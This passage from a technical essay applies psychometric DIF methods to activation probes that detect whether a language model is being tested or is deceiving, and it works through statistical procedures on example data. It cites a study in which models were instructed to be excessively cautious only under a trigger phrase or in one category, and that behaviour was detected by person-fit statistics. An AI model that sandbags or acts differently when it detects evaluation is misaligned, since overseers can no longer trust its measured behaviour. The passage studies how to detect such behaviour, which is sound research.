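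Whether DIF counts as uniform therefore depends on the scale. Question 2 in the table has a constant gap of 20 percentage points, but in log odds the gap is 1.35 for strong students and 0.98 for weak ones. The same is true for probes, because the score s of a logistic regression probe is a log odds. A template that adds 1 to every score raises the probe's estimated probability of a test from 50 to 73 percent for a borderline text, but only from 95 to 98 percent for a clear one.

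When γ is not zero, the focal curve is steeper or flatter than the reference curve. With δ = −1 and γ = −0.25, the focal group's disadvantage grows from 0.25 at an ability of −3 to 1.75 at an ability of 3. The curves cross only at −4, where there are few if any students. Wallin and Huang point out that the curves don't have to cross within the range of students' abilities for DIF to be nonuniform. If they do cross there, the question favours one group among weak students and the other among strong students, and an average over all students may show no DIF.

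A probe's target concept often has only two values, such as "test" and "not a test". Nonuniform DIF then means that a format shifts the scores of tests and ordinary requests by different amounts. Devbunova's crossed probe may be an example. It classified ordinary requests as evaluations more often in benchmark format than in casual format, but it classified actual evaluations that way slightly less often. However, the evaluations in the two formats came from different datasets.

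### Where DIF comes from

Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, use a second ability to explain why equally able students would answer differently. They call the ability that a test should measure the target ability, θ, and any other ability that affects the answers a nuisance determinant, η. In their example, a mathematics test has word problems that require sophisticated written English, so mathematics is the target ability and reading is a nuisance determinant.

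In their model, the chance of a correct answer is P(θ, η), and this function is the same for every student whatever the group. An analyst who matches students only on θ sees an average over η:

T_g(θ) = E[P(θ, η) | θ, group = g].

Here E means the average over students in group g whose target ability is θ. The question is biased against the focal group at θ if this average is lower for the focal group than for the reference group.

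Suppose that, among students at one level of mathematical ability, fluent readers solve a word problem 80 percent of the time and poor readers 40 percent. If 90 percent of the reference students at that level are fluent readers, the reference average is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 percent. If only half of the focal students are fluent, the focal average is 60 percent. The groups differ by 16 points despite equal mathematical ability, although fluent readers in both groups have the same chance of solving the problem.

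The gap disappears if the problem requires no reading or if the two groups read equally well. In this account, DIF requires both a problem that involves reading and a difference in reading between the groups, a combination that Ackerman and Ma (2024) call a "perfect storm" in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*. The difference in reading must exist among students of equal mathematical ability. If focal students read less well only because they are weaker at mathematics, which goes with weaker reading in both groups, matching on mathematics removes the difference.

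Shealy and Stout also explain that faults too small to detect in single questions can matter together. If each of ten one-mark word problems lowers the focal group's success rate by two percentage points, the group loses an average of 0.2 marks on the test. They therefore designed their procedure to test several questions at once. Roussos and Stout (1996), in *A multidimensionality-based DIF analysis paradigm*, build on this. They first form a hypothesis about the extra dimension, then test a bundle of questions that share it. For probes, a natural bundle would be all the texts that use one template, though averaging across them could still hide a few texts with large shifts.

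DIF can have causes other than a second dimension. Ackerman and Ma also describe DIF between groups that have identical distributions of both abilities but solve the problem in different ways. A poor statistical model can produce apparent DIF too. Wallin and Huang cite a study of TIMSS, an international mathematics and science assessment, in which some of the DIF disappeared once the researchers allowed for asymmetric response curves.

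### Concept and format as the two dimensions

For a probe, the target concept takes the place of mathematics and format takes the place of reading. In the additive model of activations, a text's score is

s = b + T(w·c) + N(w·f) + noise,

where T is 1 for a test and 0 otherwise, N is 1 for a four-option layout and 0 otherwise, and b is a constant. The probe measures the second dimension if w·f is not zero. This produces DIF if the two groups have different shares of four-option texts among texts with the same T.

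When an analyst compares four-option texts with chat messages, the groups differ in layout by construction, so any nonzero w·f produces DIF. When the groups are two sources, the gap also depends on how often each source uses the layout. Suppose w·f is 0.25, and 80 percent of the ordinary requests from one source have four options, compared with 20 percent from the other. The average gap is then 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.15, which is less than the layout's effect of 0.25 on a single text.

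The analogy assumes that the amount of the target concept in a text is separate from the text's format, so that two texts can be equal on the concept and differ in format. It also treats format as a quantity that moves the score in a consistent direction. Length fits this fairly well, but templates are categories, and source style covers vocabulary, tone and much else. Shealy and Stout regard the extension to several nuisance dimensions as straightforward, though an analyst would still have to decide which ones to include. The additive formula would fail if a template changed how the model represents the concept. That would resemble Ackerman and Ma's case, in which groups solve a problem in different ways.

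A further assumption is that the concept is the same property in both formats. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for personality tests designed for people and then given to language models. They argue that if measurement invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the trait differs between people and models. A similar ambiguity applies to deception probes. A false statement from a default assistant may be a lie, while the same words from an assistant playing a flat-earther may be acting. If a probe scores them differently, the probe may be flawed, or the two statements may not be equally deceptive.

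The result also depends on the collection of texts. Stout (2002), in *Psychometrics*, notes that a test can measure one dimension in one population and more than one in another. Ackerman and Ma illustrate this with story problems at a fourth-grade reading level. Some fourth graders can't read them well, so their answers reflect both reading and mathematics, whereas the answers of competent fifth-grade readers mainly reflect mathematics. Likewise, a probe may show no sensitivity to layout when every text is a chat message, but a lot when the set also includes exam items.

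Probe builders have an advantage over exam designers because they can rewrite a text in another format and compare the two versions, while exam designers can't change a student's upbringing. The comparison is fair only if the rewriting leaves the concept unchanged.

In this version, texts are treated as students and the probe as a test question. DIF is then a fault in the probe, so identifying a faulty text requires assigning these roles differently.

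### A template that makes a text more test-like

Whether a score difference counts as DIF depends on how the concept is defined. The exam version of the bread request scores 0.25 higher than the chat version. If "being tested" means that someone is using the text to evaluate the model, both versions have the same value, because the person only wanted help with bread, so the difference in score is DIF.

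If the concept is instead how strongly a text suggests a test, the four lettered options count as evidence. The exam version therefore has more of the concept, and at least some of the 0.25 is impact. To look for DIF under this definition, an analyst needs a text that suggests a test equally strongly without the layout, which might be a chat message saying, "I'm checking whether chatbots know about sourdough." If the exam version still scores higher than that message, the probe gives the layout too much weight as evidence of a test.

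A third possible concept is whether the model believes the text is a test. Devbunova's standard probe wrongly classified nearly all the rewritten requests as evaluations, and so did the model in its own answers. If the concept is the text's actual purpose, the probe's gap between rewritten and casual requests is DIF. If the concept is the model's belief, and its answers reflect that belief, most of the gap is impact.

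Wallin and Huang show that an analyst who matches on only part of the intended concept can mistake a real difference in the concept for DIF. Suppose wording that reveals a test counts for 1 toward the concept and a four-option layout counts for 0.25. A probe that scores every text exactly this way measures the concept perfectly. An analyst who matches texts on wording alone will still find a gap of 0.25 between the layouts and may report it as DIF. Matching on both wording and layout removes the gap.

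Shealy and Stout use the same calculation, averaging over a dimension that the matching leaves out. They call the result bias because they have already decided that reading is not part of mathematics. If reading were part of what the test should measure, the same gap would indicate incomplete matching, and researchers cannot decide which case applies using any statistic computed from the responses.

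### A long text that contains more of the concept

Length causes the same problem even when the template is constant. For example, an ideal probe might score the sentences in three answers that contain some lies, giving each lie a 1 and each true sentence a 0. One version of the probe adds the sentence scores and another averages them.

| Answer | Sentences | Lies | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
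| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the concept is the number of lies, the fair comparison is between A and C, which have one lie each. The average has DIF by length because it falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the sum is 1 for both and has none.

If the concept is the proportion of sentences that are lies, the fair comparison is between A and B, and the results reverse. The average is 0.5 for both answers, while the sum rises from 1 to 5.

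If the concept is whether the answer contains a lie, all three answers are equal and both versions have DIF, because the sum gives B a higher score than A and the average gives C a lower score than A.

The scores are identical in all three cases, and only the definition of the concept changes. A "deceptive" label on all three answers doesn't show which definition the dataset's builder intended. If an analyst matches on that label and the long answers usually contain more lies, a score gap between long and short answers could be DIF or impact.

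The definition of the concept therefore has to come from outside the scores. Shealy and Stout face the same problem, because their procedure needs a set of questions that measure only the target ability. They describe choosing those questions as "really an issue of construct validity" (whether a test measures what it should) and leave it to expert opinion or outside data. A probe builder would do well to define the concept before scoring any texts, because afterwards it is easy to turn DIF into impact by deciding that the format was part of the concept all along.

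## Choosing what counts as the item and what as the respondent

A DIF analysis compares groups of respondents. Format is a property of the text, so treating texts as the respondents fits the method, but it reveals only faults in the probe. To find faulty texts, an analyst has to assign the roles differently or add a step.

| Set-up | Respondents | Items | Groups | What the analysis flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
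| Model families | Models, each with its own probe | Texts | Families such as Llama and Qwen | Texts that the families read differently |
| Paired formats | Models, each with its own probe | Texts, each in two versions | The two formats | Texts whose score changes with format |
| Several probes | Texts | Probes for one concept | Formats | Probes |
| Explanatory model | Models, each with its own probe | Texts | None | Texts whose label and format don't account for their score |

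No published study appears to have applied any of these set-ups to activations. The closest work looks for DIF in language models' right and wrong answers. *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications* (2021) instead uses a neural network to detect DIF in simulated responses.

### Comparing model families

When models are the respondents, the analyst trains a probe on each model's activations and records how it classifies each text. Every model reads the same texts, so a text's concept and format don't vary between respondents. The analyst instead has to match the models by probe accuracy, because one model's probe may be more accurate than another's. A text has differential item functioning (DIF) if probes from different model families classify it differently even though they are equally accurate on the other texts. This method doesn't require rewriting texts,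 but it requires many models from each family.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, used this design with people as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group. They tested an older and a newer version of each of three chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 22 multiple-choice chemistry questions that 931 students had answered and 40 questions from a university entrance exam with over 4,800 human respondents. They matched people and chatbots on the rest score, the number of other questions answered correctly, and then used logistic regression, which flagged ten questions on each test. On one chemistry question, 92 percent of the chatbots' answers were correct, compared with 43 percent of the students'.

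A simpler method based on odds ratios flagged 17 chemistry questions and 29 entrance exam questions, including all 20 that the regression flagged. But the published lists show opposite directions for each of those 20. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat this as disagreement between the methods. The raw percentages agree with the regression, so the direction labels in the odds-ratio list may be reversed.

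To measure false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. The regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam in any run. In chemistry, it flagged three questions in 8 to 11 runs each, and strong students did barely better than weak ones on all three. They recommend excluding any question whose correlation with the score on the remaining questions is below 0.2. A probe builder could likewise exclude texts that accurate and inaccurate probes classify about equally well.

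A comparison of model families can miss a format effect that all the families share. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) compared five families of open models on five benchmarks. For each question, they estimated one effect per family and required the five effects to add up to zero, so each effect is a departure from the average family. Suppose the four-option layout raises the bread request's score by 0.25 in all five families. Every family then equals the average, so all the effects are zero and the comparison does not flag the text. If the layout instead raises the score by 1.25 in one family and has no effect in the others, the average rise is still 0.25, but that family's effect is 1 and the others are −0.25, so the text stands out.

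A format effect common to all models is likely, because researchers often train the probes for different models on the same texts, as Wang and colleagues did for seven models. If the texts confound format with the label, every probe can learn the same shortcut. An outside group could provide a standard that doesn't depend on any model, as people do in the chatbot study. For probe texts, human readers could judge which texts look like tests, and the analyst could compare their judgements with the probes' classifications. This would reveal a format effect common to all the probes, provided that the format didn't influence the readers too.

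Family differences seem to be real properties of questions. Zheng and Yang estimated them separately in two halves of their data, with no uploader's models in both halves. The median correlation between the two sets of effects ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 across the benchmarks. The causes of these differences are less clear. Two language models labelled the content of 250 questions with large effects and 250 matched controls, without being told which were which, and no content category reliably distinguished the two groups. In the chatbot study, two chemistry experts found explanations, such as diagrams and subtle wording that put chatbots at a disadvantage. But the experts saw which questions the analysis had flagged and in which direction, and they didn't examine unflagged questions for comparison.

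### Giving every model both formats

In the paired set-up, each model's probe scores the bread request as a chat message and as an exam item, and the analyst averages the difference over models. Probes on different models have different scales, so the analyst first divides each difference by a measure of that probe's scale, such as the gap between its average scores for tests and for ordinary requests.

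*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) applies this kind of contrast to languages. It pairs a model's answers to the same questionnaire item in Chinese and English and averages the differences. The study does not call the result DIF in the conventional sense, because it does not adjust for an underlying trait. Without that adjustment, a model that gives higher ratings to everything in Chinese shows a difference on every item.

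Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, made such an adjustment. They ran 102 open models on 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from a translated version of MMLU in seven languages. For each language they estimated every question's difficulty b from the model

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where θ is a language model's ability in that language. A question can have a higher b in Swahili than in English because the models are worse at Swahili generally, which is impact. To remove this general difference, Dhar and colleagues needed anchors, meaning questions that they could assume to be free of DIF. They ranked the questions by difficulty in each language and chose the quarter whose ranks varied least across languages. They then aligned each language's scale with the English one using the anchors,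 and tested each remaining question for a leftover difference in difficulty.

On average across languages, 48.3 percent of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8 percent of the tested MMLU questions differed significantly from their English versions. The MMLU rate ranged from 21 percent in Spanish to 69 percent in Swahili. Dhar and colleagues conclude that instability is a property of particular questions rather than of a language as a whole, and they suggest retranslating or removing the affected questions.

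The percentages exclude the anchors. In the mathematics set, 63 of the 250 problems were anchors, so the 48.3 percent is about 90 of the other 187 problems, or 36 percent of the whole set. Choosing the most stable questions as anchors also raises the rate among the rest. The analysis used the same answers to choose the anchors and to test the other questions, so it can't confirm that the anchors are free of DIF.

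When formats take the place of languages, the adjustment removes information that a probe builder wants. If the exam layout raises the anchor texts and the bread request by 0.25 each, the bread request has no DIF relative to the anchors, because the analysis flags only texts that move more or less than the anchors. The general rise is still a fault, but it lies in the probe or its training set. An analyst should therefore report both the average shift and each text's departure from it.

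The method is weakest at the rewriting step, because a faulty rewrite can change a probe's score for reasons unrelated to layout. In Devbunova's early rewrites, for example, the rewriting model sometimes filled in an answer. Translated tests have the same problem, since a faulty translation makes a question harder just as a real language effect does. A flag therefore applies to a pair of texts, and someone has to read both to find out which is at fault.

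### Treating the texts as respondents

The several-probes set-up needs only one language model. Suppose an analyst has five probes for "being tested", each trained on a different collection of texts. To check one probe, the analyst matches exam items with chat messages that have the same average score from the other four. If the probe scores the exam items higher than the matched chat messages, it has DIF.

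Checking each probe against the average of the others works only if most of the probes are sound. Suppose that texts vary continuously in how strongly they express the concept, that four of the five probes add 0.25 to the score of any text with a four-option layout, and that the fifth ignores layout. To check the fifth probe, the analyst matches texts on the average of the other four, which includes the extra 0.25. An exam question is therefore matched with a chat message that expresses the concept 0.25 more strongly, and the fifth probe scores the exam question 0.25 lower. The four faulty probes each show a difference of only 0.06 in the other direction. The analysis therefore flags the only sound probe, and if all five probes added 0.25, it would flag none of them.

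Exams usually have dozens of questions, but few researchers build dozens of probes for one concept. The probes also need different training texts. Five probes trained on the same benchmark questions and chat logs would probably share a fault, which would put the analyst in the second of these situations.

An advantage of treating texts as respondents is that the analyst doesn't have to reduce format to two groups, such as "short" and "long". Wallin and Huang describe models in which an item's parameters can depend on several characteristics of the respondent at once, including continuous ones. For texts, these could be length, source and template. The models can also include interactions, for cases where a template affects long texts more than short ones. If nobody recorded the format, mixture models can infer groups from the scores alone, but Wallin and Huang warn that such groups may reflect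 only an unusual distribution of the trait, with no DIF.

### Person fit

The analyst needs a person-fit statistic to flag a single text in this set-up. This statistic measures how unusual one respondent's pattern of answers is. A student who fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones has an unusual pattern, even if the total score is average. The student may have copied the hard answers or been careless with the easy ones.

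A common person-fit statistic is l_z. In the notation of Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, it can be written as

l_z = Σ (X − P) log(P/(1 − P)) / √( Σ P(1 − P) [log(P/(1 − P))]² ),

where both sums run over the questions. For a probe, X is 1 if the probe classifies the text as a test and 0 if it doesn't. P is the probability of that classification for a text at the same overall level. The numerator is the log-likelihood of the observed answers minus its expected value, and the denominator is its standard deviation. A large negative value means that the pattern is improbable.

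Suppose two lenient probes classify texts at a given level as tests 90 and 80 percent of the time, and two strict probes do so 20 and 10 percent of the time.

| Probe | Expected to classify as a test | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 90% | Test | Not a test |
| Lenient | 80% | Test | Not a test |
| Strict | 20% | Not a test | Test |
| Very strict | 10% | Not a test | Test |
| l_z | | 0.82 | −5.07 |

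Both texts have two "test" classifications out of four, but text A has the most likely pattern and text B the least likely. The statistic identifies text B but doesn't show why it has that pattern. Text B could be the exam version of the bread request, if the two strict probes respond to layout and the lenient ones don't. It could also be a text on a topic that only the strict probes' training set covered.

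A format that affects every probe alike leaves no such trace. If the layout raises all four probabilities, the bread request looks like an ordinary text with more of the concept. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) encountered the same limit in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study of safety benchmarks with models as respondents. They instructed models to be extremely cautious during an evaluation. In some runs the instruction applied only to one category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The l_z statistic detected at least 80 percent of these runs, with a cutoff that also flagged 10 percent of ordinary models. For caution that applied to every question, they used another test, which compares a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate. The equivalent test for a probe text would compare its score with its score in the original format, which again requires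 rewrites.

Having few probes also makes it harder to set a cutoff for l_z. Analysts often compare l_z with a standard normal distribution. Sinharay explains that this is wrong when they estimate the respondent's level from the same answers, because l_z then varies less than the normal distribution implies and the test flags too few respondents. A correction exists, but it is exact only in the limit of infinitely many questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided the issue by setting their cutoff from the l_z values of 171 real models on 196 questions.

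With four probes, only six patterns have exactly two "test" classifications, so an analyst can list them all. If the stated probabilities are right and the probes err independently, text A's pattern should occur in 88 percent of texts with two "test" classifications and text B's in 0.07 percent. But probes that share training texts don't err independently, so odd patterns will be more common than this calculation suggests.

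*Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) describes two common ways to handle respondents with poor person fit, removing them or giving their answers less weight. Giving less weight seems safer for probe texts because an odd pattern may come from a rare but genuine example of the concept, and removing all such texts would leave the probe with only typical ones.

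### Explaining a text's score by its format

Explanatory item response models estimate how much of an item's difficulty comes from features that the analyst has recorded. Applied to probe texts, the model could be

log odds(model m's probe classifies text i as a test) = θ_m + β_i,

β_i = β₀ + β₁(label) + β₂(length) + β₃(source) + β₄(template) + ε_i.

θ_m is how readily the probe on model m classifies texts as tests, and β_i is how readily probes classify text i as a test. In an exam, −β_i would be the item's difficulty. The coefficients estimate how much the label and each part of the format contribute to β_i, and the residual ε_i is the part of β_i they don't explain.

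A text can have a small residual even when its format makes false alarms much more likely. Suppose a short request in chat form has a predicted β of −2, the exam template adds 1.5, and the extra length adds 0.2. The exam version of the bread request then has a predicted β of −0.3. If the estimated β is −0.4, the residual is only −0.1, and the text looks normal. Without the template, the prediction would be −1.8, so for a probe with θ = 0, the template has raised the chance of a false alarm from 14 to 43 percent. This effect appears in the coefficient β₄, which adds the same amount to the prediction for every text with that template.

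A large residual means that a text's β differs from what its label and format predict. For example, the chat message "I'm checking whether chatbots know about sourdough" has a predicted β of about −2, but probes might give it 0.5, a residual of 2.5. This is probably because its wording suggests a test. Other texts may have large residuals because of a wrong label or an unrecorded feature, such as a doubled start marker. To find texts whose β is shifted by format, an analyst should therefore rank them by the format terms in the equation, and use the residuals to choose texts to read for other causes.

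Sizeable residuals are likely. In a related task, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 school test questions (*Finding Words Associated with DIF*). The wording explained 4 to 32 percent of the variance, depending on the groups compared. Many of the words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the tests were meant to include. The coefficients for probe texts need the same caution, because part of β₃ may reflect the concept if one source contains more realistic tests than another.

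The explanatory model needs no rewrites, but each format must occur with both labels, or the regression can't separate β₁ from β₄. With a single probe, the model reduces to an ordinary regression of the scores on label, length, source and template. This is easy to run, but the residuals then mix unusual features of the text with peculiarities in how one model represents it, and separating these requires responses from several models.

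### How many models, and how independent

Three of the set-ups need many models. With 102 models, the standard error of a difference in difficulty between two languages is at least 0.28 in log odds, if the two sets of answers count as separate samples. A shift usually has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant at the 5 percent level. With ten models, it has to exceed about 1.75, which is more than the average shift of 1.14 that Dhar and colleagues found for the mathematics problems. Probe scores are continuous and carry more information than right or wrong answers, so ten models might do better, but their estimates would still be rough.

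Estimates for single items are unstable even with more models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and selected the 25 AdvBench prompts that best separated the models in one half. In the other half, these prompts kept only 28 percent of their estimated power to separate models. Adding prior distributions, which pull extreme estimates toward typical values, raised this to 68 percent. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, had answers from 71 models to 1,100 medical questions but could not get stable estimates from a single statistical model with several abilities, so they fitted a separate one for each of 11 topics. This suggests that estimating concept and format as two dimensions may also be difficult. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions and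 found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable results for individual items when there are few models or their abilities are not normally distributed.

Probing further reduces the number of usable models because it requires access to their activations. The 192 models in the safety study include GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which outside researchers can question but not probe. Computing time is less of an obstacle. Dhar and colleagues generated 568,900 answers in about 280 hours on a single type of graphics processor, and reading a text for a probe takes less computation than generating an answer.

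Many of the available open models are also variants of one another. If 20 of them derive from one Llama model, they may all misread a text for the same reason, and counting them as 20 independent respondents overstates the evidence. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective number of respondents as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number, m is the number in each cluster of relatives and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. In the chatbot study, each of the six chatbots took each test 20 times, and the analysis drew on a pool of 120 "artificial students". If runs of one chatbot have a correlation of 0.5 on a question, the 120 are worth about 11 independent respondents. At a correlation of 0.9 they are worth fewer than seven. The check with random samples of people can't detect this problem, because the people in those samples were independent of each other.

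Zheng and Yang took more care to keep their respondents independent. They had up to 5,000 models per benchmark, but allowed at most five per uploader in each family and kept all of an uploader's models in the same half of the data. For the rankings, they used only one model per uploader in each family. The main result held when they repeated the analysis without models whose names suggested they were merged or distilled from others. Two uploaders can still start from the same Llama model, so the respondents are not fully independent.

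A single model may have 32 or more layers, but they are poor substitutes for separate respondents. Each layer adds to the activation from the layer below, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. Devbunova's probe misclassified about the same share of rewritten requests at every layer. By the formula, 32 layers with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 1.1 respondents. Checkpoints saved during one training run have a similar problem, and early ones may not represent the concept at all.

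A new random seed is useful only if it changes the probe. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so refitting it with another seed gives the same probe. Resampling the training texts gives different probes, and their spread shows how much a text's score depends on which texts are in the training set. Retraining the whole language model from another seed produces a more independent respondent, but few researchers could afford to train dozens. The new model also learns from the same data as the old one, so comparing them can't reveal a bias that comes from that data.

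Whether such substitutes are good enough depends on the population of interest. A claim that a text misleads probes in general requires evidence from a range of unrelated models. A developer who monitors one model with one probe only needs to know how far each text's score moves between formats on that model, and can use resampled probes to estimate the margin of error. Each resample should leave out both versions of the text being tested, because including a text in a probe's training data influences that text's score.

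## Detection procedures, worked through on probe texts

An analyst first decides what counts as the item and what counts as the respondent. A DIF procedure then needs each respondent's response, group and value on the matching variable. It compares respondents from different groups that have the same value on that variable. The procedures differ mainly in how they summarise this comparison. They all depend on a sound matching variable, but format can contaminate that variable too.

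In both worked examples, the response is whether a probe fires, meaning it classifies a text as having the target concept. The reference group is the plain or casual format, and the focal group is the templated format.

### The standardisation index

The standardisation index is an average difference in percentages between matched groups. The analyst sorts respondents into strata with equal values on the matching variable and calculates

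D = Σ w_k (F_k − R_k) / Σ w_k,

where F_k is the share of focal cases in stratum k on which the probe fires, R_k is the same share for the reference group, and w_k is the weight of the stratum. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, list several possible weights, including the number of focal cases in each stratum and equal weights for all strata. By convention, an index of 0.05 in either direction is moderate and 0.10 is large.

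Example 1 uses Devbunova's published percentages for layer 24. It treats the texts as respondents, the probe as the item, and the label as the matching variable, so there are two strata.

| Probe | Stratum | Casual (reference) | Benchmark (focal) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Evaluation | 0.000 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| Standard | Deployment | 0.000 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Crossed | Evaluation | 1.000 | 0.985 | −0.015 |
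| Crossed | Deployment | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.072 |

With equal weights, the index is 0.967 for the standard probe and 0.029 for the crossed one. The standard probe is at nearly ten times the threshold for large DIF, while the crossed probe is below the threshold for moderate DIF. The index varies little across the five layers for which Devbunova gives figures, from 0.967 to 0.971 for the standard probe and from 0.017 to 0.037 for the crossed one.

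The weights matter more for the crossed probe because its two differences have opposite signs and partly cancel. Its index would exceed 0.05 if deployment texts had more than about three quarters of the weight. The index is also an estimate, and if each group contributed about 215 held-out texts (a fifth of 1,076), its 95 percent interval would run from roughly 0.01 to 0.05.

The analysis flags the standard probe but no single text, because each text enters the calculation only as part of a percentage.

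### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure comes from biostatistics and estimates a single odds ratio across all the strata. Holland and Thayer (1986) applied it to test questions in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*. Dorans and Holland report that the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test publisher, used this procedure to detect DIF and standardisation to describe it.

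Example 2 uses invented data and treats a single text as the item. A hundred models are given the text in plain form, and another hundred are given it in a template. Each model has its own probe. The analyst sorts the models into three strata by how readily their probes fire on other texts.

| Stratum | Plain, fired (A) | Plain, not fired (B) | Template, fired (C) | Template, not fired (D) | AD/N | BC/N |
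|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Middle | 15 | 15 | 22 | 8 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| High | 24 | 6 | 27 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Sum | 49 | 51 | 69 | 31 | 5.7 | 15.7 |

N is the number of models in the stratum, which is 80, 60 and 60. The common odds ratio is

α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N) = 5.7/15.7 = 0.363.

Among models in the same stratum, the odds that a probe fires on the plain version are 0.363 times the odds for the template. Put the other way, the template multiplies the odds by 2.75. ETS converts the ratio to a scale called delta, on which zero means no DIF:

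delta = −2.35 ln(0.363) = 2.38.

The positive sign means that the probes fire more readily on the focal version, here the template.

The standard error requires a longer formula. Write R_k for AD/N, S_k for BC/N, P_k for (A + D)/N and Q_k for (B + C)/N in each stratum, and R and S for the sums 5.7 and 15.7. The variance of ln α is then

Σ P_k R_k / 2R² + Σ (P_k S_k + Q_k R_k) / 2RS + Σ Q_k S_k / 2S²,

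which comes to 0.0345 + 0.0536 + 0.0194 = 0.1075. Its square root is 0.328, and multiplying by 2.35 gives a standard error of about 0.77 for delta.

The significance test compares the number of times the probes fired on the plain version with the number expected if format made no difference. In the low stratum, the probes fired 30 times in 80 readings, so the expected number for the 40 plain readings is 15. The other strata give 18.5 and 25.5, for a total of 59. The observed total is 49, a shortfall of 10. The continuity correction subtracts 0.5, because counts can only be whole numbers. The variance of the total is 10.3, so

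chi-square = (10 − 0.5)²/10.3 = 8.8,

with one degree of freedom. A text without DIF would give a value this high about three times in a thousand.

The odds ratio is hard to interpret when a probe almost always or almost never fires. In Example 1, the standard probe never fired on a casual text, so α is zero and delta is infinite. If the crossed probe's four groups were of equal size, its α would be 0.015/0.072 = 0.21 and its delta 3.7, well above the threshold for large DIF, although its standardisation index is only 0.029. A change from 0 to 7 percent is small in percentage points but enormous in odds. An analyst should report both the odds ratio and the standardisation index when firing rates are near 0 or 100 percent.

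Mantel-Haenszel can also miss nonuniform DIF. Suppose the probes fire on 10 of 40 plain readings and 20 of 40 template readings in one stratum, and the reverse in another. The template doubles the firing rate in the first stratum and halves it in the second, but both sums are 10, so α is 1 and delta is zero. The standardisation index is also zero.

### The A, B and C classes

ETS combines the size of delta with a significance test. *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria* (2008), from NAEP, the US national survey of school achievement, gives the rules as follows.

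- A: delta does not differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level, or is smaller than 1 in absolute value.
- B: any item that is in neither A nor C.
- C: delta is larger than 1.5 in absolute value and significantly greater than 1.

At NAEP, a committee of test developers and subject specialists then decides whether a C item is biased.

The text in Example 2 has a delta of 2.38, well above 1.5, but whether that is significantly greater than 1 depends on the test. It is (2.38 − 1)/0.77 = 1.79 standard errors above 1. That is enough for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, which requires 1.645, and would put the text in class C. It is not enough for a two-sided test, which requires 1.96, so the text would be in class B. NAEP's page doesn't specify which test to use. Winsteps' *DIF*, the guide to a widely used analysis program, uses the two-sided test. *What is the information in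 the DIF analysis output?*, which documents another program, requires the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the odds ratio to be below 0.65 for class C. The interval here is 0.19 to 0.69, so the text would be in class B under this rule too.

Even a bad text often fails to reach class C. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule often has low detection rates even in large samples. With a standard error of 0.77, the estimate must exceed 2.27 to pass the one-sided test, and a text with a true delta of 2 would pass only 36 percent of the time. If the true delta is exactly 1.5, the estimate falls below 1.5 about half the time, however many models read the text.

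### Logistic regression

Logistic regression can test for uniform and nonuniform DIF separately. The full model is

log odds(fires) = β₀ + β₁m + β₂F + β₃mF,

where m is the matching variable and F is 1 for the template and 0 for plain text. Briggs, in a tutorial also titled *Differential Item Functioning*, fits three versions, one with m alone, one that adds F and one that also adds the product mF. If adding F improves the fit significantly, the text has uniform DIF. If adding the product improves it further, the DIF is nonuniform. The statistic for each step is twice the gain in log-likelihood, and the analyst compares it with a chi-square distribution.

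The regression can use a continuous matching variable or treat strata as categories. With strata, it closely resembles Mantel-Haenszel, and on Example 2 it gives β₂ = 1.01, almost the same as −ln α. The test statistic for format is 10.0. The statistic for the interaction is only 0.1, because the template raises the log odds by similar amounts in the three strata (1.10, 1.01 and 0.81). On the example with reversed strata, where Mantel-Haenszel detected nothing, the statistic is zero for format and 10.8 for the interaction.

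Briggs applied both methods to a mathematics test of 31 questions, taken by 755 female and 745 male students. Eight questions showed significant DIF under Mantel-Haenszel, with three in class B and none in class C. The question with the largest delta, −1.45, favoured male students. On that question, the regression statistic was 18.5 for the group and 0.002 for the interaction, so the DIF was uniform.

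### SIBTEST

SIBTEST is Shealy and Stout's procedure for testing one question or a bundle of them. For a single text, it leaves that text out, stratifies the models by their total score on the others, and computes

β = Σ π_k (R_k − F_k),

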